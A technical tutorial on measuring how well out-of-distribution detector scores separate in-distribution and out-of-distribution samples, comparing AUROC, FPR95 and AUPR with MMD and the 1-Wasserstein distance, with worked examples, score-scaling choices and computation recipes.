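# Maximum mean discrepancy and the 1-Wasserstein distance as measures of how well a detector's scores separate two samples

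## Detector scores and the usual measures of detection quality

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the 1-Wasserstein distance (W1) measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Researchers use them, among other things, to judge out-of-distribution detectors, which are programs meant to detect when a trained model receives an input unlike its training data. An example of such an input is a photograph of a house number given to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles. The detector gives each input a single number, called its score. If the detector works, familiar and unfamiliar inputs get different scores, and MMD and W1 measure how different the two sets of scores are.

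An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from another source. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and showed how to evaluate a detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel paired existing datasets, using test images from the classifier's own dataset as ID inputs and images from an unrelated dataset as OOD inputs. This kind of evaluation has since spread beyond images. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) inject faults into the flights of a simulated lunar lander and score each moment of the flight with eight detectors. They still report the two measures that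 Hendrycks and Gimpel used, along with several others.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier with K classes computes K raw outputs for an input x, the logits f₁ to f_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(fⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that the largest of these probabilities tends to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. The simplest score is therefore the negative of that maximum, s(x) = −maxⱼ pⱼ, so a higher score means "more likely OOD". *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine* (Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues, 2021) uses the same convention, and all later scores in this report follow it.

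A classifier's top probability can be badly wrong as a probability and still be a usable detector score. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. But in about 90% of random pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability.

The second common score is the energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute directly from the logits:

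E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

The temperature T is a positive constant, often 1. Training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data, so OOD inputs tend to have higher energy and the score needs no change of sign. Liu and colleagues plot −E because they want ID inputs to have the higher values. Their example pairs an image from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, with an image from SVHN, which contains house numbers. The classifier was trained only on CIFAR-10. Its top probabilities for the two images are 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

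With T = 1, the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a made-up example, the logits 10, 0, 0 and the logits 5, −5, −5 give exactly the same probabilities, with a maximum of 0.9999, while the energies are about −10 and −5.

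The detector flags an input as OOD if its score lies above a threshold t and accepts it otherwise. Because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear, the usual practice is to set t from ID scores alone. Tonin and colleagues set t so that 95% of the training scores fall below it, and Liu and colleagues choose t so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

### Error rates, F and G, and the ROC curve

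Let F(t) and G(t) be the cumulative distribution functions of the ID and OOD scores, so that F(t) is the share of ID scores at or below t and G(t) is the share of OOD scores at or below t. The detector flags inputs that score above the threshold t, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − F(t), the share of ID inputs it flags, and its detection rate is 1 − G(t), the share of OOD inputs it flags. Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, write both rates this way and subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. The difference is F(t) − G(t), the vertical gap between the two curves at that threshold.

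Four ID scores (1, 2, 3 and 4) and four OOD scores (3, 5, 6 and 8) are enough to work out every measure by hand.

| Threshold t | F(t) | G(t) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. For the small sample, the curve rises vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.75), moves horizontally to (0.25, 0.75), slopes up to (0.5, 1) and stays level from there. The slope comes from the tie at 3, because lowering the threshold below 3 flags one ID input and one OOD input together.

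AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ID input, with ties counting one half, so it can be computed by counting pairs. The sample has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The OOD scores 5, 6 and 8 are each higher than all four ID scores, which contributes 12. The OOD score 3 is higher than 1 and 2, ties with 3 and is lower than 4, which contributes another 2.5. The AUROC is therefore 14.5/16, or about 0.906. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores inputs at random gets 0.5 on average.

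FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With four ID scores, the detector has to accept all of them, because three would be just 75%, so the threshold is 4. One of the four OOD scores, the 3, is at or below it, so FPR95 is 0.25. Lower is better. The name makes sense only if ID is the "positive" class, as in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), so that a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts.

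Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed the definitions in the literature in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found that some papers treat ID as positive, some treat OOD as positive, and a few don't state the choice. If OOD is positive, "FPR at 95%" means the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the small sample, the threshold must then drop below 3 to catch all four OOD scores, so the detector also flags the ID scores 3 and 4, and the result is 0.5 instead of the 0.25 obtained with ID as positive. Treating OOD as positive also requires OOD scores to set the threshold, and no one has these when the detector goes into service.

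A detector can look good by AUROC and poor by FPR95. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before it takes the top probability. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set and got an AUROC of 89.9% but an FPR95 of 50.9%, which means that the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted about half of the SVHN images.

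The last of the usual measures, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. In the small sample, precision stays at 1 while the detector catches the first three of the four OOD scores. To catch the fourth, it must also flag the ID scores 3 and 4, and precision falls to 4/6. If each precision value is weighted by the recall it adds, the area is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4/6 = 0.917. If each ID score occurred ten times, the last precision value would fall to 4/24 and AUPR to 0.792, but AUROC and FPR95 would not change.

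AUPR depends on how many ID and OOD inputs the test set contains and on which kind counts as positive, so Hendrycks and Gimpel report it with each kind as positive. On a test with one ID image for every two OOD images, their baseline had an AUPR of 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive, where random guessing would give 33% and 67%. The AUROC was 95% in both cases.

### Order without size

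AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. AUPR also depends on the proportions of the two classes. Changing the highest OOD score in the small sample from 8 to 800 leaves all three measures unchanged, as does any transformation that preserves the order of the scores and any ties.

Measuring only the order of scores is a strength when the task is to flag inputs, because it lets one compare scores that have no common unit, such as an energy and a probability. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason as well. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the best possible score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at the input, because it attains the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Any strictly increasing function of that ratio has the same ROC curve and is therefore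 just as good.

Papers on detectors often show pairs of histograms, one for the ID scores and one for the OOD scores. One reason to report a distance alongside the usual measures is that it summarises each pair in a single number, which makes dozens of pairs easier to compare. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about videos, uses the Wasserstein distance in this way for a related problem, comparing the confidence scores of right answers with those of wrong ones. One advantage of this distance is that it has the same units as the confidence score.

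A distance also responds to the size of the gap between the two sets of scores. With ID scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a detector that gives the OOD inputs 5, 6, 7 and 8 and one that gives them 50, 60, 70 and 80 both have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0. The first works perfectly only if its threshold is between 4 and 5, while the second does so with any threshold between 4 and 50. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show this with simulated detectors that have the same AUROC to four decimal places but very different histograms. They describe the standard measures as reflecting how much the two histograms overlap, but not how well they separate. W1 can still change after AUROC has reached 1, and so can MMD, within limits that depend on its settings.

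AUROC's ceiling matters in practice because some detectors are already close to it. Zhang and Du list five recent detectors of defects in photographs of manufactured goods, all with a pixel-level AUROC between 98.6% and 99.3% on two standard datasets. They propose integrating the gap F − G over the thresholds, counting it as negative wherever G lies above F. This signed area, A, equals W1 if G never lies above F. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a closely related measure, AUTC, which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds between 0 and 1 and equals (1 − A)/2.

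Measures based on the size of score differences can rank detectors differently from measures based on the order of scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a detector that adds an approximate Gaussian process to the network, on CIFAR-10 against a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs. ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) and let through fewer OOD images at 95% acceptance (4.3% against 14.1%). SNGP had the better AUTC (26.4% against 33.6%, where lower is better). Its ID scores lie close to 0, which widens the area between the curves even though more OOD scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold. For flagging images at that threshold, ODIN is the better choice on this test. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also concede that rescaling the scores changes AUTC, and W1 has the same weakness.

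A large gap between mean scores also doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs reliably score higher than ID inputs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes three uncertainty scores on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as ID and newborns as OOD. The score with the largest ratio of OOD mean to ID mean, 1.705, had the lowest AUROC, 0.778, compared with 0.815 for the best. Most of its values were near zero in both groups, and both groups had a long tail of high values. The ratio of means is a cruder measure than MMD or W1, but a higher MMD or W1 can also occur with a lower AUROC.

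### Distances on inputs, on scores, and as scores

Distances first appeared in this literature as a way to compare datasets. In their 2017 paper on ODIN, Liang and colleagues studied how the similarity of images relates to the difficulty of detection. They used a Gaussian kernel to compute the MMD between the images of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and those of each OOD set. This calculation doesn't involve the detector, so an excellent detector and a useless one tested on the same pair of datasets would have the same MMD.

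Tonin and colleagues trained detectors on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each of six scoring methods, two of their own and four from others, they computed both MMD and W1 between the scores of the training images and those of each of four OOD datasets. They took a larger distance to mean that a score was better suited to detection. This distance depends on the scoring method as well as the two datasets.

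Some detectors also use a Wasserstein distance to compute their scores. Gao, He and Pu (2025), in *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function*, take the internal features that a network computes for a single image, scale them to unit length, and measure the W1 distance from that vector to a mean vector and to a vector of zeros. The image's score is the negative of the smaller distance, and the full method averages it with scores computed the same way from the logits and the softmax probabilities. Gao and colleagues then evaluate the detector with the usual AUROC and FPR95. Their method uses W1 to get one number per image, whereas Tonin and colleagues get one number from two whole samples of scores and can compute it whatever formula produced the scores.

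## Preparing the two samples of scores

Before computing a distance between two samples of scores, one has to choose which ID scores to use, which direction counts as "more likely OOD", and what scale to put the scores on. The scale has no effect on AUROC or FPR95, but it can change W1 more than twentyfold. Two papers can therefore report very different distances for the same detector on the same images.

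### Which ID scores to use

The ID scores can come from the detector's training images or from images held back from training. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) says the usual practice is to split the ID data into one part for building the score and another for evaluating it. Tonin and colleagues instead used the training scores for their distances. If the model fits its training images more closely than new images of the same kind, held-out ID images will get higher scores than training images, and part of the measured distance will be unrelated to OOD inputs.

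Tonin and colleagues checked the size of this effect by treating the 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST as if they were OOD and comparing their scores with those of the 60,000 training images. A detector that scores the two sets alike should have an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%. Five of the six methods came close, with AUROCs between 49.7% and 54.1%. The sixth, a variational autoencoder that scores images by reconstruction error, had an AUROC of 65.8% and an FPR95 of 80.1%. If both sets of its scores were normal with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to a mean test score about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean training score (√2 · Φ⁻¹(0.658), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function).

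The distance between the training scores and the held-out ID scores is worth computing for every detector, because it limits how much the choice of ID sample can change the distance to the OOD scores. This limit follows from the triangle inequality, which holds for W1 and for MMD at a fixed bandwidth. If the training scores are 0.05 from the held-out scores and 1.5 from the OOD scores, using the held-out scores instead changes the OOD distance by at most 0.05. If those two distances are 0.58 and 0.70, the distance from the held-out scores to the OOD scores could be as small as 0.12.

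Training data don't always cause problems. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) fitted two detectors, DoSE and Typicality, once on training data and once on validation data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, fitting on validation data raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.812 for DoSE and from 0.790 to 0.803 for Typicality, but on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, it made both slightly worse. This evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the data used to fit the detectors, not the ID scores in the comparison. Held-out scores are still the better default because a deployed detector scores only new inputs.

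### Direction

Some scores are higher for familiar inputs. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), a paper on telling genuine printed codes from counterfeits, accounts for this by giving each score a sign, +1 if it measures distance from genuine samples and −1 if it measures similarity to them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, also treat the sign as a fixed property of each method.

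The sign has to be fixed before anyone looks at the OOD scores. According to *Tools to identify linear combination of prognostic factors*, people in medical statistics choose whichever direction gives an AUROC of at least 0.5. Doing this for a detector would require OOD labels, which nobody has once the detector is in use. It also might not help, because *Testing the Test* (2026) found that the better direction can depend on the class of anomaly.

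Reversing the sign of every score changes an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.1 but leaves W1 and MMD unchanged, so neither distance can be used to detect that a detector ranks the two samples in the wrong order. Reversing the sign in only one sample is worse because it makes the distance meaningless. The two energies in the example from Liu and colleagues, −11.19 and −7.11, are 4.08 apart, but the gap becomes 18.30 if one file stores the energy and the other stores its negative.

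### Why the scale matters

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing transformation changes it. Such a transformation can change the distances, because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD scores follow one with mean 4 and variance 1. G is then F moved 4 units to the right, so W1 is 4. The AUROC is Φ(4/√2), or 0.998. Replacing every score s with exp(s) changes the ID mean to 1.65 and the OOD mean to 90.02, because exp(s) has mean exp(μ + ½) when s is normal with mean μ and variance 1. G still never lies above F, so W1 equals the difference between the two means, about 88.4. The AUROC is still 0.998, and for each threshold on the old scores there is one on the new scores that flags the same inputs. This choice of scale arises whenever a score could be either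 a probability or its logarithm.

The raw scores of two detectors are rarely on the same scale. *CORE* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 30 for the energy score and −1 to 1 for a cosine similarity. W1 between two sets of cosine similarities therefore can't exceed 2, however good the detector is, while W1 between two sets of energy scores can be 10 even when the sets overlap. *Geometry over Density* (2026) notes that the scale of raw scores also varies with the kind of images, so it can change even within one method.

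### Five scales compared

The four ID scores (1, 2, 3 and 4) and four OOD scores (3, 5, 6 and 8) from the previous section show how the common scales behave. In the last column of the table, the highest OOD score is 800 instead of 8. The AUROC is 0.906 in both columns.

| Scale | W1 with top score 8 | W1 with top score 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3 | 201 |
| Min-max over both samples | 0.43 | 0.25 |
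| Pooled mean and standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| ID mean and standard deviation | 2.68 | 180 |
| Ranks | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Raw scores are the right choice when one detector is tested on several OOD sets, because all the scores are in the same unit and no rescaling can add error.

**Min-max rescaling** subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) rescale an energy this way before combining it with a second score. W1 then also lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to interpret. Zhang and Du define their signed area on this scale, and it reaches 1 only if every ID score is 0 and every OOD score is 1. Its weakness is that the range depends on only two scores. In the table, raising the top score to 800 moves the OOD sample away from the ID sample, yet the min-max distance falls from 0.43 to 0.25 because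 the other seven scores then lie within 0.01 of zero.

*DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting signs of disease in endoscopic images, and rescales all scores to between 0 and 1 before plotting them. On the Kvasir-v2 dataset, the ID and OOD scores of a rival detector, NERO, both bunch up near zero, while those of DBMF spread out, and the paper describes DBMF's separation as much clearer. But with the same type of image network, NERO has an AUROC of 92.73% against DBMF's 94.55%, and an FPR95 of 18.96% against 18.40%, so at 95% acceptance the two let through almost the same share of unhealthy images. A few very high NERO scores would be enough to produce the bunching, and W1 on the rescaled scores would then exaggerate DBMF's advantage. On a harder dataset, GastroVision, NERO's scores bunch even more and its FPR95 is much worse (76.74% against 51.90%), so a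 reader can't tell from the plots alone whether bunched scores reflect worse detection or only the rescaling.

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) takes the lowest and highest scores from the training set instead. OOD scores then don't affect the range, though they can fall outside it. The range still depends on extreme values, which depend on the sample size. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of computer intrusion detection, calculates that a new harmless score exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1) if all the scores come from the same source and none are tied. For one model that used the validation maximum as its threshold, keeping only part of the validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464 on the same test scores.

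**Pooled standardising** subtracts the mean of all the scores together and divides by their standard deviation. (Standardising each sample by its own mean would erase the very difference that the distance is meant to measure.) Tonin and colleagues centre their scores and scale them to unit variance before plotting, but they name no scale for their table of distances. Extreme scores have less influence on the result here than on raw scores, and detectors with different units become comparable. The drawback is that the gap between the samples is itself part of the standard deviation. If a share p of the pooled scores is ID, the two variances are σ_F² and σ_G², and the means differ by d, then the pooled variance is

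pσ_F² + (1−p)σ_G² + p(1−p)d²

The first two terms can't be negative, so the pooled standard deviation is at least d√(p(1−p)), and the standardised difference of means is at most 1/√(p(1−p)). This ceiling is 2 for samples of equal size and about 2.86 for six ID scores for every OOD score. Standardised W1 has the same ceiling, even where F and G cross. This is because W1 is the smallest average gap over all pairings of ID scores with OOD scores, and for any pair a and b, measured from the pooled mean, pa² + (1−p)b² is at least p(1−p)(a−b)².

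For the two normal distributions above, pooled standardising gives the same detector a W1 of 4/√5 = 1.79 with equally sized samples and 2.33 with six ID scores to one OOD score. If the OOD mean moves from 4 to 40, W1 with equally sized samples rises only from 1.79 to just under 2.

**ID standardising** subtracts the mean of the ID scores and divides by their standard deviation, so neither the OOD scores nor the sample ratio affects the unit. *Geometry over Density* does this so that one threshold can serve several kinds of images. Shin and Kim compute the mean and standard deviation from validation images that the classifier labelled correctly, then keep them fixed. They point out that this leaves AUROC unchanged and expresses every score in ID standard deviations. Only the division changes the distance between the two samples, since subtracting the mean shifts both equally.

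ID standardising doesn't undo a nonlinear transformation. In the exponential example, the ID standard deviation becomes 2.16, so the standardised W1 is 40.9, compared with 4 before the transformation. Also, if a detector gives nearly all ID inputs the same score, the ID standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it can make the distance enormous.

**Ranks** replace each score with the share of ID scores below it, counting ties as one half. Medical statisticians call these placement values, as in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) use similar conversions to combine scores that have no common unit. Ranks are unaffected by outliers and by any increasing transformation of the scores. But they discard the size of the gaps between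 scores, and if F and G don't cross, W1 on ranks is just AUROC minus one half.

Zhang and Du offer a compromise for samples with extreme scores. They measure the gap between F and G only between two thresholds set from the ID scores. The lower threshold is the median plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from the median. For the upper one, they fit a standard model of distribution tails to the highest tenth of the ID scores and choose the point with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. If F and G don't cross, the area between them within this range equals W1 after every score outside the range is moved to the nearest threshold. A score of 800 then counts no more than a score at the upper threshold.

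### Saturated probabilities, ties and infinite values

Top softmax probabilities need care because computers round them. With two classes, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the other by about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), this rounding affected 92% of a vision transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 at 16 bits, 82% at 32 bits and 1.9% at 64 bits. The AUROC for telling right from wrong predictions was 69.3%, 85.9% and 94.9% respectively. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem in search systems, where these artificial ties make results unstable if the evaluation ignores them.

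Rounding the probabilities to 32 bits changes each score by less than one ten-millionth, so W1 computed on them stays almost the same even though AUROC falls by nine points.

*A Call to Reflect* recommends either converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. The first is safer for comparing detectors, because the second can change the order of the scores. This can happen because, as *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) explains, softmax depends on all the logits and isn't an increasing function of any single one. For example, the logits 2, 0, −10 give a top probability of 0.881, and the logits 2.5, 0, 0 give 0.859. Dividing all six logits by a temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.982 and 0.987, which reverses their order.

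Another way to avoid the ties is to compute the logarithm of what the top class leaves over, directly from the logits:

log(1 − max pⱼ) = log Σ_{i≠top} exp(fᵢ) − log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

This gives the same ordering as −max pⱼ and stays finite when the probability rounds to 1. But it is on a different scale, so its W1 isn't comparable with a W1 computed on probabilities.

Taking the logarithm after rounding would give minus infinity instead. Converting ranks into normal quantiles, the idea behind the z-values in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), can also produce infinite values, because a rank of exactly 1 has no finite quantile. AUROC can still be computed with an infinite score, which ranks first or last. W1 becomes infinite if a single OOD score is infinite and the ID scores are finite, and standardising fails. Deleting the infinite OOD scores is a poor remedy, since they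 may belong to the inputs that the detector separates best.

### A default recipe

1. Split the held-out ID data in two. Use one part to set the scale and the other to compute the distances, so that the scores under test don't choose their own unit. Report the distance between training and held-out ID scores as a baseline.
2. Fix the sign of each method from its formula, and check that both files of scores follow it.
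3. Compute the scores from 64-bit logits. Count the ties and infinite values, and if an infinite value remains, replace it with a stated finite limit.
4. Divide both samples by the standard deviation of the first ID part. If a few extreme ID scores dominate that number, use 1.48 times the MAD, which equals the standard deviation when scores are normal. The MMD bandwidth has to change by the same factor if MMD is to stay the same.
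5. Publish the divisor, the sample that supplied it and any logarithm in the score. Yue and colleagues standardise the two parts of their score without stating which sample they used, and a reader can't reproduce the unit from that.
6. Compute AUROC before and after the rescaling. A difference points to a reversed sign, to rounding, or to a scale that someone applied to only one sample.

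## Computing and reading the 1-Wasserstein distance

W1 is usually pictured as moving sand along the score axis. The sand has a total weight of 1 and starts with 1/n at each of the n ID scores. It must end with 1/m at each of the m OOD scores. W1 is the smallest average distance the sand can travel to get there.

A plan is a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X on its own follows the ID distribution and Y on its own follows the OOD distribution. W1 is the smallest average gap that any plan achieves:

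W1 = min E|X − Y|

Both distributions need a finite mean. W1 is also called the earth mover's distance and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) reprints a historical note that calls the name "Wasserstein" very questionable, because several mathematicians found the distance independently.

Finding the best plan is a hard problem for points in a plane or in space. For scores, which lie on a line, two formulas give the answer directly:

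W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

The first integral is the area between the two cumulative curves. The second averages the gaps between matching ID and OOD quantiles, such as the two medians or the two 90th percentiles. Here F⁻¹(u) is the lowest score at which F reaches u. Both integrals measure the same region, the first in vertical strips and the second in horizontal ones.

### Why sorting solves the transport problem

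*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives a short proof of both formulas. It starts from the fact that the gap |x − y| between two numbers is the total length of the thresholds t between them. So the average gap under any plan is the integral, over all thresholds, of the share of sand that crosses each one.

For any threshold t, a share F(t) of the sand starts at or below t and a share G(t) must end there, so every plan moves at least a share |F(t) − G(t)| across t. Therefore, no plan can have an average gap smaller than the area between the curves.

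One plan that reaches that minimum draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and moves sand from the ID quantile F⁻¹(U) to the OOD quantile G⁻¹(U). The sand starts at or below t exactly when U ≤ F(t) and ends there exactly when U ≤ G(t), so the sand that crosses t is the sand with U between F(t) and G(t). All of it crosses in the same direction, and the amount is |F(t) − G(t)|.

For two samples of equal size, this plan sends the lowest ID score to the lowest OOD score, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, reach the same result by uncrossing pairs. For example, with ID scores 1 and 4 and OOD scores 3 and 5, the crossed plan sends 1 to 5 and 4 to 3, a total distance of 4 + 1 = 5. Uncrossing it sends 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, a total distance of 2 + 1 = 3. Uncrossing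 a pair never increases the total distance, so one can repeat it until the OOD scores are in the same order as the ID scores.

For W1, uncrossing sometimes leaves the total distance unchanged. Sending 1 to 6 and 2 to 5 gives a total of 8, and so does sending 1 to 5 and 2 to 6. Ramdas and colleagues state in their proof that uncrossing strictly reduces the total, which is true for the squared distances discussed below but not always for W1. The formula still holds, but other plans may have the same total as the sorted one. De Angelis and Gray show that if every OOD score is above every ID score, all plans have the same average distance, which equals the difference between the two means.

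### The calculation

When the two samples are the same size, W1 is the average absolute gap between scores in the same position after each sample is sorted. The small sample from the first section has ID scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and OOD scores 3, 5, 6 and 8. The gaps are 2, 3, 3 and 4, so W1 = 12/4 = 3.

The area formula gives the same number. F and G change only at observed scores, so the region between them consists of rectangles.

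| Interval of scores | F − G | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 3.00 |

The rectangles also handle samples of different sizes, which is the normal case in tests of detectors:

1. Put all n + m scores in one list and sort it.
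2. For each pair of neighbours in the list, compute F as the number of ID scores so far divided by n, and G as the number of OOD scores so far divided by m.
3. Multiply |F − G| by the distance between the neighbours, and add up the products.

The samples can differ in size, so there is no need to discard scores from the larger one. Without the OOD score 6, for example, the areas add up to 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.42 + 0.67 + 1.00 ≈ 2.83. Each ID score then holds 1/4 of the sand and each OOD score must receive 1/3, so some of the piles have to be split. From the pile at the ID score 2, 1/12 moves to the OOD score 3 and 1/6 moves to the OOD score 5.

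Sorting takes almost all of the running time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of scores. A general transport solver has one unknown for each pair of an ID score and an OOD score, so 60,000 ID scores and 10,000 OOD scores would give it 600 million unknowns. Ramdas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the running time of every known exact algorithm for the general problem grew faster than the cube of the sample size.

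In Python, the standard call is

`scipy.stats.wasserstein_distance(id_scores, ood_scores)`

The function accepts samples of different sizes and optional weights. An example in SciPy's documentation provides a quick check of an installation, since the distance between the samples 0, 1, 3 and 5, 6, 8 should be exactly 5. SciPy also has `wasserstein_distance_nd` for points with several coordinates. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (Lu, 2025) describes how that function turns the problem into a linear program, which isn't needed for detector scores because they are one-dimensional. In R, `wasserstein1d` from the `transport` package does the same job as SciPy's one-dimensional function (R Documentation, *Compute the Wasserstein Distance Between Two Univariate Samples*).

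A common mistake is to pass histogram heights in place of scores. For example, `wasserstein_distance([0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0])` returns 0 because the numbers are treated as scores, and each list contains two zeros and a one. The correct call for comparing histograms passes the bin centres as both sets of values and the heights as the two sets of weights. With bin centres 0, 1 and 2, the distance is then 1, because the only filled bins are one step apart.

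### Means and spreads

W1 is never smaller than the absolute difference between the mean scores. The mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles, and the average of the absolute gaps between quantiles is at least the absolute value of the average gap. De Angelis and Gray prove that W1 equals the absolute difference between the means under stochastic dominance, when one distribution has the higher score at every quantile. The equality also holds if F and G touch, as long as they never cross. In the small sample, the means are 2.5 and 5.5 and the curves don't cross, so W1 is 3.

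When the two cumulative distribution curves cross, W1 is larger than the absolute difference between the means. Let the ID scores be 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the OOD scores be 1, 2, 7 and 8. Both means are 4.5 and the AUROC is 0.5, but when both sets are sorted and paired in order, the scores in each pair differ by 2, so W1 is 2.

Comparing W1 with the difference of means therefore shows how much of the area lies on the wrong side. Write Δ for the OOD mean minus the ID mean. The area where F is above G, minus the area where G is above F, equals Δ, and the two areas add up to W1. So

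area where F > G = (W1 + Δ)/2

area where G > F = (W1 − Δ)/2

The second area covers the thresholds at which the detector flags a larger share of ID inputs than of OOD inputs. In the example with equal means, each area is 1. Δ takes one extra line of code, so it's worth printing next to every W1. It also reveals a reversed detector, for which Δ is negative.

Normal distributions have a closed form. If the standard deviations are σ_F and σ_G, and δ = σ_G − σ_F, the gap between matching quantiles is Δ + δz, where z is the standard normal quantile. W1 is therefore the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean Δ and standard deviation |δ|. Statisticians call the distribution of such an absolute value a folded normal, and *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) gives its mean, which in this notation is

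W1 = |δ| √(2/π) exp(−Δ²/(2δ²)) + Δ (2Φ(Δ/|δ|) − 1)

If the standard deviations are equal, δ is 0, every quantile moves by the same amount, and W1 is |Δ|. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) splits the distance into a part due to location and a part due to spread, and in this case assigns all of it to location. If the means are equal, W1 is √(2/π) · |δ|, or about 0.80 times the difference between the standard deviations.

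The next table compares three OOD distributions with ID scores that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also includes a column for W2, a related distance discussed below.

| OOD mean | OOD standard deviation | W1 | W2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.673 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.500 |

W1 rises from row to row while the AUROC falls, because W1 reflects differences in spread that a single threshold can't fully use to separate the samples.

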